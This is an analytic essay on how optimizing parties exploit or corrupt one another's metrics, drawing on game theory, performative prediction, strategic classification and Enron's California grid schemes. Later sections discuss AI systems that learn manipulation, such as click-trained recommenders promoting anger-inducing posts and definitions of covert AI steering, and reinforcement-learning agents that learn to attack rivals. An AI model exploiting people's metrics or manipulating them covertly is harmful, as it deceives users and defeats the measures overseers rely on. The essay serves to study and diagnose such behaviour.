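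The classification also assumes that the investigator knows the agents' objectives and that the agents pursue them competently. Hammond and colleagues discuss failures caused by incompetence or vulnerability separately. For parties that optimize a metric, the result depends on which table the investigator uses. If the two newspapers care about share, their objectives are completely opposed, and the scheme has no category for their loss of readers. Their headline war counts as a conflict if they care about the number of readers instead.

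Knowing the agents' objectives isn't enough to predict their behaviour either. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports that when prompts describe a game as not zero-sum and ask language-model agents to maximize their own payoff over several rounds, the agents tend to maximize the players' total payoff rather than play a Nash equilibrium. Most models can play a best response if the prompt explicitly tells them to. So an operator can change how the agents behave without changing their payoffs, and cooperation between them doesn't prove that their interests coincide.

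### Rivals who never touch and exploiters with no quarrel

*Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) criticizes the split into common and opposed halves, using an example in which each player gets 1 for one choice and −1 for the other, regardless of what the other player does. The players could be two bakers in distant towns, each choosing between a good recipe and a bad one. If the first picks the good recipe and the second picks the bad one, the opposed half is 1 for the first baker and −1 for the second, even though neither affected the other's result. The formula compares the bakers' payoffs, so the opposed half is nonzero whenever one does better than the other.

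*Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (2016) uses four components instead of two, one of which is equivalent to both a zero-sum game and a common-interest game. The bakers' game is of this kind. Adding each baker's earnings to the other's payoff would give both bakers the same payoff, and subtracting those earnings instead would make the game zero-sum. Neither change would give either baker a reason to switch recipes.

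*Flows and Decompositions of Games* separates out a "nonstrategic" part of each player's payoff, which depends only on what the others choose. This makes sense for predicting behaviour, because a player can't change that part, but it is less useful for judging harm. In the padding dilemma, Ana gets 3, plus 1 if she pads, minus 2 if Ben pads. The 2 points she loses when Ben pads belong to the nonstrategic part. Without that part, she and Ben would be like the bakers, each choosing what is best for themselves without affecting the other.

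The paper acknowledges that the nonstrategic part can determine whether an equilibrium leaves room for a Pareto improvement. An investigator should therefore keep that part and, before splitting the game in two, check whether either party's choice changes the other's payoff. The bakers fail this check, while Ana and Ben pass it.

Interests can also conflict when the parties can't influence each other's metrics. Two students at different schools might compete for a scholarship that goes to whoever gets the higher exam score. Neither can change the other's score by studying, so if one student's score is a poor guide to ability, the rival didn't cause that.

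Conversely, one party can exploit another even when their goals have no built-in conflict. In one such model by Manheim, the opponent learns what the victim selects for and chooses a metric that helps the opponent only because of that selection. Manheim calls this choice "purely parasitic".

For example, suppose a charity gives a grant to whichever applicant reports reaching the most people. A consultant who earns a fee if a client wins shows the client how to inflate its count. The consultant doesn't care how much good the grant does. If the client wins and wastes the money, the charity loses. If the client happens to be the best applicant, the charity loses nothing and the goal table shows no conflict over the award, even though the consultant did the same thing. An investigator who looked for exploitation only where goals were opposed would miss the second case, and the consultant could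 use the same trick on the charity next year.

### How much a conflict of interests proves

A conflict in the goal table can reveal a motive, but conflicts are so common that finding none can be more informative. If the parties have identical preferences over outcomes, none of them could have gained by setting back the others' goals, so the investigator can look instead for missing information or incompatible conventions. The same conclusion doesn't follow if their goals are merely unrelated, as the consultant's and the charity's were.

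The goal table can also show whether the parties had an alternative they would all have preferred. For this, it has to list everything they stood to gain, including gains from outside the shared system, such as the side payment in the three-party example.

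## Checking whether anyone anticipates the others

A goal table can show that a party had a reason to hinder another, but not whether it considered what the other would do. Manheim's definition of accidental steering requires that at least one party failed to anticipate what happened, so an investigator has to find out how each party took account of the others when it chose.

An oblivious party treats the others as fixed. It may have studied them once or never noticed them, but it doesn't revise its plans when they change theirs. An adaptive party responds after the others move, each time assuming that they won't move again. An anticipating party chooses its action based on how it expects the others to respond.

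### One market with and without foresight

Suppose two firms sell the same product, which costs nothing to make. If they make q₁ and q₂ units, every unit sells for 120 − q₁ − q₂, and the price can't fall below zero. A firm's profit is its output times the price.

If the rival makes q units, a firm that makes x units earns x(120 − q − x). This is zero at x = 0 and at x = 120 − q, and highest halfway between them, so the firm's best response is to make 60 − q/2 units. A firm with the market to itself would make 60 units.

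Two adaptive firms that both start at 60 each cut to 30. Each then sees the other at 30 and moves to 45, then to 37.5, then to 41.25, and so on towards 40. At 40 each, the price is 40 and each firm earns 1,600. This is a Nash equilibrium, but in every round on the way there, each firm wrongly assumed that its rival would repeat its last choice.

Now suppose the first firm can commit to an output before the second one chooses, and knows that the second will respond with 60 − q₁/2. The price will then be 60 − q₁/2, so the first firm earns q₁(60 − q₁/2), which is highest at q₁ = 60. The second firm produces 30 units and the price is 30, so the first firm earns 1,800 and the second earns 900.

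Firms that look ahead can also keep a truce. If both limit output to 30, the price is 60 and each earns 1,800. Either firm could earn 2,025 by cheating and producing 45, its best response to 30, which would leave the other with 1,350. But if both firms would then produce 40 in every later round, the cheat gains 225 once and loses 200 in each of those rounds. Keeping the truce is then worthwhile as long as the chance of another round is always above about 53%.

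| Behaviour | Outputs | Price | Profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both adapt | 40 and 40 | 40 | 1,600 and 1,600 |
| First commits, second adapts | 60 and 30 | 30 | 1,800 and 900 |
| Both commit to 60 | 60 and 60 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Both hold back | 30 and 30 | 60 | 1,800 and 1,800 |

A firm with foresight can therefore raise its profit from 1,600 to 1,800 either by taking business from its rival or by cooperating with it. Customers would prefer the first, because they would pay 30 instead of 60.

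The outputs alone don't show which firms had foresight. Suppose an oblivious firm settled on 60 when it had the market to itself and never reconsidered. An adaptive rival that enters later will settle at 30, and the two will earn 1,800 and 900, exactly as if the first firm had planned it. Similarly, the two adaptive firms that started at 60 both produced 30 in the next round. Anyone who saw only that round might have concluded that they had a truce.

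### Stable points and Nash equilibria

The firms in this market all knew how their own output affected the price, but machine-learning systems often don't account for even their own effects. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a bank whose model rates a loan applicant as likely to default. The bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay and can cause the default the model predicted. Researchers call this performative prediction. If the bank later retrains its model on the loan records, the model learns from data it helped create.

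*Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to several parties. One example is a group of navigation apps that forecast travel times and recommend routes. Drivers follow the recommendations, which changes the traffic, so each app's data depend on what all the apps recommended.

In their notation, player *i* chooses a model xᵢ. Its data zᵢ come from a distribution Dᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ), which depends on every player's model. The player wants to make its average loss on those data as small as possible. A change to its model affects that loss in two ways:

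- directly, because the new model performs differently on the same data
- indirectly, because the new model changes the data

At a performatively stable point, each player's model is the best one for the current data, so retraining on that data would change nothing. But the players have ignored the indirect effect of their models on the data. At a Nash equilibrium, each player has accounted for the direct and indirect effects and still can't do better by changing only its own model.

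Firms that ignore their own influence on the price can produce very different amounts from firms that account for it. In the market example, the price corresponds to the data. Making one more unit brings in the current price, which is the direct effect, but also lowers the price of everything the firm already makes, which is the indirect effect. A firm that looks only at the current price will want to make more whenever the price is above zero, so two such firms can stop adjusting only when the price is zero, for example at 60 units each. Firms that count both effects stop when the price equals their own output, which happens at 40 each. Two firms unaware of their own influence can therefore produce the same amounts as two firms that both tried to commit first.

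Narang and colleagues proved that players can reach a stable point by repeated retraining if their data don't react too strongly to the players' models. For each player, they calculate a ratio that is larger when models shift the data more and when shifts in the data change the player's loss more sharply. The square root of the sum of the squared ratios is ρ. If ρ is below 1, there is exactly one stable point, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by ρ or less. If every player's ratio is 0.5, ρ is about 0.71 for two players and 0.87 for three. With four players ρ reaches 1, so the guarantee no longer applies.

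Reaching a Nash equilibrium requires stricter conditions. The main result requires ρ to be below 0.5 and a further condition on how the players' models influence the data. Narang and colleagues describe these conditions as strong. But the players don't need to know much about one another. One method works if each player knows how its own model affects its data, even if it doesn't know how its rivals' models do. Another lets the players learn these effects by adding small random changes to their models and watching how the data respond.

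Neither concept describes the firm that committed first, because that firm also took its rival's response into account. Game theorists call this setup a Stackelberg game, and Narang and colleagues leave a version with several learners for future work. A Nash equilibrium is poor evidence of anticipation, because a party can reach one by learning about its own influence without predicting how anyone will respond.

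In a simulation based on Uber and Lyft rides in Boston, Narang and colleagues tested what happens when players ignore some of these effects. Two platforms set prices at 11 locations, and the researchers assumed that a 50% price rise would cut demand by 75%. When one platform ignored all effects of prices on demand and the other ignored none, the better-informed platform earned more than it would have at the Nash equilibrium. But when at least one platform accounted for the effect of its own prices and ignored only its rival's, both earned less than at the equilibrium.

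The better-informed platform took its rival's current prices into account but didn't predict how the rival would respond to its own prices. It still profited from the rival's ignorance. The exact results depend on how demand is assumed to respond, but they are enough to show that a party can gain from another's ignorance without planning to.

### Instability without hostility

Adaptive parties don't always settle down. If three firms share the market and each produces 20 units, each one's best response is 40. When they all move to 40, the price falls to zero and each one's best response is 20 again. They can keep switching between 20 and 40 forever, each earning 600 per round on average, when each could earn 900 by staying at 30. An outsider might mistake this for a price war that regularly stops and restarts.

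Adjusting more cautiously helps the firms settle. If each of the three moves only halfway towards its best response, they go straight from 20 to 30 and stay there. At that speed, up to six firms will settle, but seven won't.

Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, proved a similar result for forecasters who all predict the same outcome. They give hedge funds as an example, since funds forecast prices and also move them by trading, and funds with more capital have more influence. In the model, the more weight the forecasters put on a factor, the less that factor contributes to the outcome. Each forecaster repeatedly adjusts its weights to reduce its error on the latest data.

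If the adjustments are small enough and some technical conditions hold, the forecasters converge on a stable point, which in this model is also the point with the lowest total error. But Piliouras and Yu also studied forecasters who use two factors and all adjust at the same fixed rate. However low that rate is, the system becomes chaotic once their combined influence is large enough. Chaotic here means that there are many starting points from which the paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and then separate again.

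In one simulation, the stable weight on the first factor was 0.7. With a combined influence of 14 and an adjustment rate of 0.05, the weight never settled, but at lower rates it reached 0.7. According to the paper's formula, if the rate is 0.05 and each forecaster has an influence of 1, eight forecasters who start near the stable point will return to it, but nine won't. All nine are only trying to forecast accurately, and the ninth need not behave differently from the rest.

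A more recent result seems at first to contradict this. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) proved that "no-regret" learners reach a form of stability regardless of how many there are or how strongly they influence the data. A learner has no regret if its long-run average loss is no worse than that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. If every player learns this way, none could have done noticeably better over the whole history by using one fixed model on the data that actually appeared.

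The guarantee covers the history as a whole, not each round, so the models may keep changing. It also doesn't cover all learners. In Farina and Perdomo's analysis, gradient descent, a standard training method, qualifies if its step size shrinks over time, but the forecasters in the chaos result use a fixed step size.

A simple example shows the difference between retraining on only the latest outcome and retraining on all past outcomes. A learner predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 if the prediction is at most 0.5 and 0 otherwise. If the learner retrains on only the latest outcome, it predicts 0 when the outcome is 1, then 1 when the outcome is 0, and repeats this forever, so its error is always as large as possible. If it retrains on all past outcomes, its predictions approach 0.5 and its squared error is about 0.25 instead of 1.

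Farina and Perdomo note that a stable solution is sometimes the worst one available. The two firms at 60 each are an example, because they earn nothing and neither sees a reason to change. An investigator therefore can't treat instability as a sign of attack, or stability as a sign that the outcome suits the parties.

### A corrupted metric with nobody strategizing

All the parties so far were trying to improve their own results. In *The natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) built a model in which a metric fails without anyone trying to do that. Its 100 laboratories never cheat and never change their methods. The metric is mainly how many papers a laboratory publishes, and the goal is true discoveries.

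Each laboratory has a level of effort, *e*, between 1 and 100. More effort reduces false positives but slows the work. In every time step, a laboratory starts a new study with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀(e). If it has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect, its false positive rate is 0.8/(1 + 0.2e). One hypothesis in ten is true, and a laboratory can publish a new finding only if it is positive.

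The laboratories start with an effort of 75. Leaving replication studies aside, the formulas give the following results for that level and for the lowest one:

| Effort | Chance of starting a study | False-positive rate | Papers per 100 steps | Share of findings that are false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75 | 63% | 5% | 8 | 36% |
| 1 | 100% | 67% | 68 | 88% |

In the model, a laboratory that makes the least possible effort publishes almost nine times as much as a careful one. Each time step removes the oldest of ten randomly chosen laboratories. The most successful of another random ten then founds a new laboratory, which inherits its methods with occasional small random changes. Over a million steps, average effort collapsed and false discoveries became common. The founders passed on methods that happened to produce many papers, and no laboratory had to notice this.

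Smaldino and McElreath then tried to stop the decline with replication studies. A laboratory lost 100 times the value of a finding if another laboratory failed to replicate it. Even when half of all studies were replications, effort still fell to its minimum, though more slowly.

In *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the model from its written description and found a coding error in one experiment. In the original, laboratories could inherit a greater tendency to do replications, but the program did not use it. In the corrected version, replications rose to nearly 100% of studies after about 730,000 steps, because they were always publishable and took little effort. They then declined as careless new research became more advantageous. The main conclusion still held, which Smaldino and McElreath (2023) confirmed in *Correction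 to: 'The natural selection of bad science'*. *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research* also reports a successful replication of the original decline in quality.

In the model, selection alone is enough to corrupt a metric, but this doesn't prove that selection did so in real science. Smaldino and McElreath also examined 44 reviews of studies in the social and behavioural sciences, published between 1960 and 2011. On average, the studies had only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this didn't improve over time. Deliberate corner-cutting could explain that just as well as selection. Smaldino and McElreath suspect a mixture of the two and think most researchers are trying to do honest work, but they admit the available evidence can't settle the matter.

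### What would reveal anticipation

Optimizers can do harm without anticipating one another, as the laboratories, the forecasters and the firms that watched only the price all did. Anticipation doesn't always lead to harm, either. In the three-party example, when the informed parties all hold back at 3, they do so because they foresee the collapse, and nobody is worse off.

The word "adversarial" can hide whether the parties' goals actually conflict. Fybish and Susnjak use "adversarial feedback loop" for cases where people change their behaviour to get a better prediction. In one of their examples, a patient exaggerates symptoms because a hospital gives extra follow-up care to anyone its model rates as high-risk. The patient has anticipated the model, but both the patient and the hospital want the patient to stay well. If there is enough follow-up care for everyone, the exaggeration may do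 little harm.

Since the outcome reveals so little, an investigator has to look at how the parties got there. Timing is the easiest thing to check. The adaptive firms made 30 each for only one round before moving to 45. If firms stay at 30, each gives up 225 in every round, which is hard to explain unless they expect their rival to respond to cheating. The firm that makes 60 while its rival makes 30 also gives up 225 in the short run, because its best response would be 45 as well. In both cases, the firm may be looking ahead, but it may also be following an old habit, so timing alone isn't conclusive.

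How a party reacts to changes can help separate those explanations. Suppose a firm announces an output of 60 every January and its rival then makes 30. One year, before the announcement, a regulator caps the rival's output at 30. The rival's output hasn't changed, so an oblivious firm will announce 60 again. A firm that chose 60 to keep its rival small no longer needs to, because the rival can't expand, so it will announce 45 and earn 2,025. Only a firm that had considered how its rival might respond would have a reason to change its plans. The test works only if the firm knows about the cap and is still free to change its output.

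Records of reasoning are more direct evidence. A memo predicting that the rival will make only 30 if the firm commits to 60 is good evidence of anticipation. AI agents that write out their reasoning can leave similar evidence, which matters for experiments on foresight and truces among agents built on Anthropic's Claude models. Learning algorithms that set prices may leave no such record, so an investigator may have to rely on how they react when a rival's options change. A missing memo doesn't prove that nobody looked ahead, especially if the people involved had reason not to write down their plans.

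## Checking whether one party exploits another's metric

To check whether one party exploits another's metric, an investigator can ask what would happen if the other party chose at random instead of selecting on that metric. If the first party's strategy would then stop benefiting it, it was exploiting the metric. A party can anticipate another without exploiting it, as two firms do when they keep a truce.

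### A gain that takes two selections

The check comes from a model that Manheim and Garrabrant use to illustrate Campbell's law, which holds that people will corrupt an indicator once decisions depend on it. A regulator selects on its metric M_R. An agent sees this and then picks a metric of its own, M_A:

- M_R = G_R + X
- M_A = G_A · X

G_R and G_A are the two parties' goals, and X is noise in the regulator's metric. Suppose each of the three is +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability. The agent moves first and discards every state in which G_A · X is −1. G_A and X are equal in the remaining states, but G_A still averages zero, so the agent has gained nothing yet. The regulator then keeps only the states where its metric has its highest value, 2. X must be +1 in those states, so G_A is also +1.

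If the regulator chose at random, the agent's filter would be worthless. The choice that Manheim calls "purely parasitic" comes from a later version of this model.

Manheim and Garrabrant write that the agent's selection makes the regulator's metric less useful, but in this version the regulator loses nothing, because G_R is +1 in every state it keeps, as it would have been without the agent.

The regulator can lose if the noise varies in size. Let G_R be +2 or −2, let X be −3, −1, 1 or 3, and let the regulator accept any state in which its metric is above zero. The averages are then:

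| States the agent keeps | Regulator's goal | Agent's goal | Agent's goal if the regulator chooses at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of them | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| G_A · X above 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| G_A · X equal to 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

An agent that keeps only the highest products keeps only the states with the most noise. In those states X is always 3 or −3, which outweighs a goal of 2 or −2. Whether the metric is above zero then depends only on X, so the regulator does no better than choosing at random. The agent has no interest in G_R, and it defeats the regulator's test because noisy states are the easiest to steer.

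A real strategy may depend only partly on the other party's selection. Both papers let X have any average and state that the agent's metric is uncorrelated with its goal until the regulator selects, but this is true only if X averages zero. If X is usually positive, a high product usually means a high G_A, and the agent gains something from its filter even without a regulator.

So a better test is how much of the gain would disappear, rather than whether all of it would. In the three-party example, the party with the side payment gains 4 by picking 4 instead of 3 while the others stay at 3. If the others picked numbers from 0 to 4 at random, it would still gain about 1.4 on average, so roughly two thirds of its gain depends on the others' efforts to protect their earnings.

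### When the exploiter wants the victim to fail

In Manheim's goal-poisoning model, the loss to the victim is direct because the victim's goal, G_V = x, is the exact opposite of the opponent's, G_O = −x. The victim relies on noisy readings of *x*, and the opponent knows which readings are the noisiest.

Suppose *x* follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The victim takes the option with the highest reading out of ten, but the opponent decides which of two pools the ten come from. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 in one pool and 3 in the other.

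| Pool | Average winning reading | Average value of *x* for the winner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less noise | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| More noise | 4.9 | 0.5 |

With the noisier pool, the victim sees a much better score but gets a worse option. The opponent gains whatever the victim loses. If the victim chose at random, *x* would average zero in both pools and the opponent would have no reason to prefer either.

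The model also lets the opponent favour options with low readings. These options tend to have low values of *x*, and offering the victim poor options would benefit the opponent even if the victim ignored the readings. This part of the strategy therefore doesn't exploit the metric.

### Enron's power plant

Manheim's real-world example is the energy company Enron. Some electricity grids use an optimization program with known criteria to decide which plants run and what price they receive. A plant's owner can therefore time its maintenance to raise the price.

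According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tapes Reveal Enron’s Power Plant Rigging*, an Enron trader phoned a 52-megawatt plant in Las Vegas on 16 January 2001 and asked an employee to "come up with a reason to go down". They agreed to call the shutdown maintenance. The plant was down for several hours the next day, while rolling blackouts hit about half a million homes and businesses in California.

A plant that isn't running sells nothing, so Enron could profit from the shutdown only if it raised the price of Enron's other power. In August 2000, Enron controlled 3,500 megawatts through contracts with other owners. A company that sells that much at the market price and withholds 52 megawatts gives up 1.5% of its sales, so it comes out ahead if the price of the rest rises by slightly more than 1.5%. CFO, a finance publication, reported that the shutdown squeezed an already tight market and raised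 prices.

California later came close to testing this. In its 2003 *Order to Show Cause Concerning Gaming and/or Anomalous Market Behavior*, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission concluded that a plan to control the electricity market had eliminated the opportunity to profit from gaming. The average real-time price fell from $275 per megawatt-hour in May 2001 to $104 in June, and the cost of grid congestion fell from $7 million to $0.5 million. These figures don't show how much of the earlier price came from gaming, because a drought and a pipeline fire had also reduced supply.

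A smaller scheme is a clearer example. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which ran much of the state's grid, paid companies to schedule power against the direction of congestion. Its goal was to relieve the actual lines, but its metric was the scheduled flow. Enron scheduled exports, collected the payments and cancelled the exports after the market closed. CAISO's *Analysis of Trading and Scheduling Strategies Described in Enron Memos* (2002) puts Enron's earnings from this at $54,000 over three days in June and July 2000. CAISO banned the practice on 21 July and did not see it again.

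Another company, Duke, had earned $33,500 in two hours that May from similar exports that never took place. The check can show where the money came from, but CAISO couldn't tell whether Duke had planned this or whether CAISO had cut the exports itself.

Enron's "Death Star" scheme also used CAISO's simplified model of the grid. Enron scheduled power in a loop, so that the schedule appeared to relieve congestion although no energy flowed as scheduled. CAISO found $14.4 million in payments between 1998 and 2002 that might have come from such loops. Enron received $2.8 million of this, and another trader, Coral Power, received $3.9 million. In many cases CAISO lacked the records to tell a loop from a genuine delivery.

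CAISO concluded that Enron's trading schemes did financial harm but typically didn't affect reliability, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cal-ISO Says Enron Didn’t Force Blackouts*. The Las Vegas shutdown is more serious for reliability because it took real supply off the market during blackouts.

Manheim describes Enron's maintenance scheduling as legal, which is hard to reconcile with what followed. FERC found that Enron's power marketers had apparently violated the Federal Power Act by gaming the market. In June 2003 it revoked what *Enron and the California Energy Crisis* (Nix, Decker and Wolf, 2021) describes as effectively the company's licence to trade wholesale energy. Three Enron traders pleaded guilty to fraud charges related to the manipulation of California's market. These actions and pleas don't establish whether the Las Vegas shutdown itself broke the law, but the check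 doesn't depend on that. An owner who moves necessary repairs to the day when they will raise prices most could exploit the grid's optimization without breaking any rule.

### Gaming and improvement

Enron's schemes did nothing for the grid, but a response to a metric can also help the party that uses it. Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a school that admits students partly by how many books their parents own, because that number predicts success. Parents who find out can improve their child's chances by buying books that nobody reads.

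In their model, a player called Jury publishes a rule, and a player called Contestant can change its features at a cost. Being accepted rather than rejected is worth 2 to Contestant, so it makes any change that costs less than 2 and gets it accepted. Suppose a book costs 0.02, and a school wants to admit children whose homes had more than 100 books to begin with. If it admits anyone with more than 100, every family that starts with at least two books will buy enough to qualify. If it requires 200, only families that started with more than 100 will find it worth buying enough to qualify. The school then makes no mistakes, although some deserving families spend almost 2 on useless books.

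In "Strategic Classification", Jury's goal is to classify people correctly by their original features, so no change that Contestant makes can turn an undeserving applicant into a deserving one. But the paper rejects zero-sum models for this problem because a good student and a good college both gain when the college admits the student.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, allow some responses to be real improvements. A student can study, cheat on a test or copy homework, and the teacher sees only the marks. With numbers from their classroom example, and assuming that every hour has the same effect, the choices look like this:

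| Activity | Test marks per hour | Homework marks per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Studying | 2 | 2 |
| Cheating on the test | 3 | 0 |
| Copying homework | 0 | 3 |

If only the test counts, an hour of cheating raises the final grade most. If the test and the homework each count for half, an hour of studying adds 2 to the final grade, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5. The student therefore studies, even though cheating raises the test mark faster and copying raises the homework mark faster. This is true for any weight on the test between a third and two thirds.

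The teacher can't always find such a weight. If cheating and copying each brought 5 marks an hour, the student could replace an hour of studying with 24 minutes of each, get the same marks and have 12 minutes left over. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that no rule that rewards higher marks can then get the student to study.

The student has the same goal and foresight in each case but studies under one rule and cheats under another, so the teacher is partly responsible for the result. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about pass marks. People close to the mark choose manipulation, which is risky but takes less effort than improving, even though improvement is more reliable. Moving the mark changes who does this, but the pattern depends on how much effort each option takes and how well it works.

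Scores alone can't distinguish gaming from improvement. In the model from *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026), both raise the measured feature equally, but only improvement changes the person's actual qualification.

Sometimes an agent can raise the metric only by advancing the goal it measures. *Learning in Reverse Causal Strategic Environments with Ramifications on Two Sided Markets* (Somerstep, Sun and Ritov, 2024) studies workers who can do better on an employer's skill test only by becoming skilled. If the job pays 100, and skilled workers pass 80% of the time and unskilled ones 30%, training is worth up to 50 to a worker. Employers who anticipated that workers would respond to this incentive earned more and got a more skilled workforce. In a more detailed model, these employers' policies also reduced workers' total welfare.

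### Why the check needs a second question

Those workers would have no reason to train if the employer hired at random, and a student who cares only about grades would not study if the teacher stopped grading. The check therefore classifies the workers and the student as exploiters, along with the cheat.

The same problem arises in most of the economy. A baker who makes good bread profits only because customers choose bread by taste. A check that treats every supplier who depends on customers' choices as an exploiter is useless for finding adversaries.

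To answer this objection, the investigator also has to ask whether the strategy would still benefit the party using it if the other party could select directly on its own goal rather than on a metric.

| Strategy | Pays if the other party uses its metric | Pays if it chooses at random | Pays if it selects on its goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baking good bread | Yes | No | Yes |
| Studying for a grade | Yes | No | Yes |
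| Cheating on a test | Yes | No | No |
| Buying unread books | Yes | No | No |
| Scheduling exports and cancelling them | Yes | No | No |

A strategy exploits a metric if it benefits the agent with the metric in place, but not in either of the other two cases. The agent in the Campbell's law model still meets this definition, because a regulator that could see G_R would ignore X, so the agent would gain nothing from its filter.

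The investigator should also test the general rule a party follows rather than a single act, because a single act can make an ordinary customer look like an exploiter. Suppose a shop sells milk below cost to gain market share. A customer who buys the milk benefits from the shop's metric, and would lose the bargain if the shop looked at profit instead. But the customer's rule is to buy wherever milk is cheapest, which saves money whatever the shops are optimizing. By contrast, a customer who opens ten accounts to collect ten new-customer discounts is following a rule that works only because the shop counts accounts.

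The second question also complicates the Enron case. A seller with ordinary market power can raise prices by withholding supply, even when buyers know what they want and what is happening. Enron also gave a false reason for the shutdown. If CAISO had acted on which plants could run, rather than on which ones reported an outage, it would have had grounds to demand the missing power. The shutdown looks like a mixture of market power and exploitation, and we can't tell from the tapes how much each contributed.

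Exploitation may do no harm, as in the case of the consultant and the charity, so the investigator still needs the goal table to find out who lost. When the school requires 200 books, a family that started with 150 and buys 50 more is gaming the rule but does not harm the school.

Both questions also require the investigator to know the other party's goal. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote the education researcher Daniel Koretz, who lists seven ways in which teachers prepare students for tests. Supporters of high-stakes testing want three of them: working more effectively, teaching more and working harder. Cheating is clearly gaming, but "reallocation" is harder to classify. If it means moving lessons towards the topics on the test, it could be gaming or a real improvement, depending on whether those topics are the ones that matter.

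### Exploitation without a plan

A trained AI system may exploit a metric although nobody planned for it to do so. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, examine this problem for systems that influence people. They compare definitions of manipulation by whether they require:

- an incentive, meaning that the behaviour increases the system's reward in training
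- intent, meaning that one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective
- covertness, meaning that the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them
- harm to the person

An incentive is the closest of the four to the exploitation check. Carroll and colleagues use causal diagrams to look for a path from the system's action to its reward that runs through a person's behaviour. In the exploitation check, we look for a path through the other party's selection and ask what the strategy would earn without it. But an incentive shows only that a behaviour would be rewarded, not that the system has learned it.

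Definitions of manipulation often include covertness. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a useful but unreliable sign, and gives guilt trips as a counterexample. Exploiting a metric doesn't require covertness either. For example, a teacher who grades students on how many questions they ask may see that they are asking questions just for marks and still have to give them the marks.

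Judging harm requires comparing an outcome with what would otherwise have happened, and Carroll and colleagues point out that this baseline is disputable. A recommendation system could be compared with random posts, posts in date order or no platform at all. The exploitation check has a similar weakness, because "choosing at random" is only one way for a party to stop using its metric. An investigator should try others, such as a fixed choice made in advance, and be suspicious of a verdict that changes with the alternative used.

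Requiring intent keeps accidents from counting as manipulation. A system that tries random actions in training might once do something covert, harmful and well rewarded, and Carroll and colleagues think a definition that calls this manipulation is too lax. But they report that researchers haven't agreed on how to measure intent. One definition they discuss requires the system to foresee the result of its action, which is hard to establish when nobody can read its model of the world.

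A weaker condition excludes accidents by requiring that the behaviour persist because it benefits the party engaging in it. A single random action fails this condition. The laboratories in Smaldino and McElreath's model meet it, even though none of them planned anything, because careless methods produce more papers and therefore spread.

A recommendation system trained on clicks could also meet this criterion. Suppose users want posts they will later be glad to have read, but click on posts that make them angry. The system may learn to show these posts without any representation of anger. If users clicked at random, these posts would do no better than others, and if users clicked only on posts they would later value, these posts would do worse. Carroll and colleagues consider it plausible that something like this has contributed to the spread of angry content and clickbait on social media.

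An investigator with access to such a system can retrain a copy in a setting where the other party doesn't respond to the metric. If the behaviour never develops, the other party's selection was probably sustaining it. If it develops anyway, it has some other source, such as manipulative text in the training data. Putting the already trained system in that setting is a weaker test, because a system that has stopped learning may continue the behaviour even when it no longer brings any benefit.

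Intent matters more for assigning blame than for diagnosis. Carroll and colleagues note that market manipulation must be intentional to be illegal in the US but not in the UK, which could matter in cases such as spoofing, where traders place orders they plan to cancel. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that one could attribute intent to an AI system based on what its designers or users intended, the product's purpose, or its foreseeable effects. Foreseeability works much as it does in negligence law, so a company could be at fault for exploitation it didn't plan but should have expected.

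## Experiments in which AI agents turn on each other

Researchers who experiment on AI agents set the agents' goals themselves and can run the same situation many times, whereas anyone who investigates a fishery or a power market has to work out what the parties wanted. The experiments are therefore a good test of the three checks. They also suggest what makes agents that merely share a system start acting against one another.

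### Learning to fight over apples

An early example is *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), which trained pairs of agents on a simple video game called Gathering. An agent earns a point for each apple it picks, and the apple grows back after a delay. Agents can also fire a beam that removes another agent from the game for a while after two hits, but hits earn no points.

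The agents learned by trial and error, each with its own small neural network. After 40 million steps of training, they fired often when apples grew back slowly and a hit removed the rival for a long time, and less often when apples were plentiful or hits had little effect. In settings where training changed how often they fired, the rate nearly always went up.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why scarcity matters. Suppose an agent can pick at most one apple per step, and needs five steps to aim and fire twice, during which it picks nothing. The rival is then gone for 25 steps. If one apple grows per step, each agent gets half an apple per step while they share. An attacker gives up 2.5 apples while aiming and firing, then gains an extra 12.5 while the rival is gone. If 1.8 apples grow per step, each agent already gets 0.9, so an attacker gives up 4.5 apples and gains only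 2.5. Attacking yields more apples than sharing if fewer than about 1.67 grow per step, although the agents' objective is the same at every growth rate.

Leibo and colleagues matched agents that had learned to be peaceful against agents that had learned to be aggressive, and used the scores as a payoff table to find out what kind of game this was. When the table showed a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma. Two aggressive agents kept knocking each other out, but each got some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one got none. The agents' interests conflicted only in part, because both did better when both were peaceful than when both were aggressive.

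Each agent treated the other as part of its environment, without anticipating the other's responses or reasoning about how it learned. Firing takes time now and brings apples later, so agents that gave more weight to future points fired more, except where apples were very plentiful.

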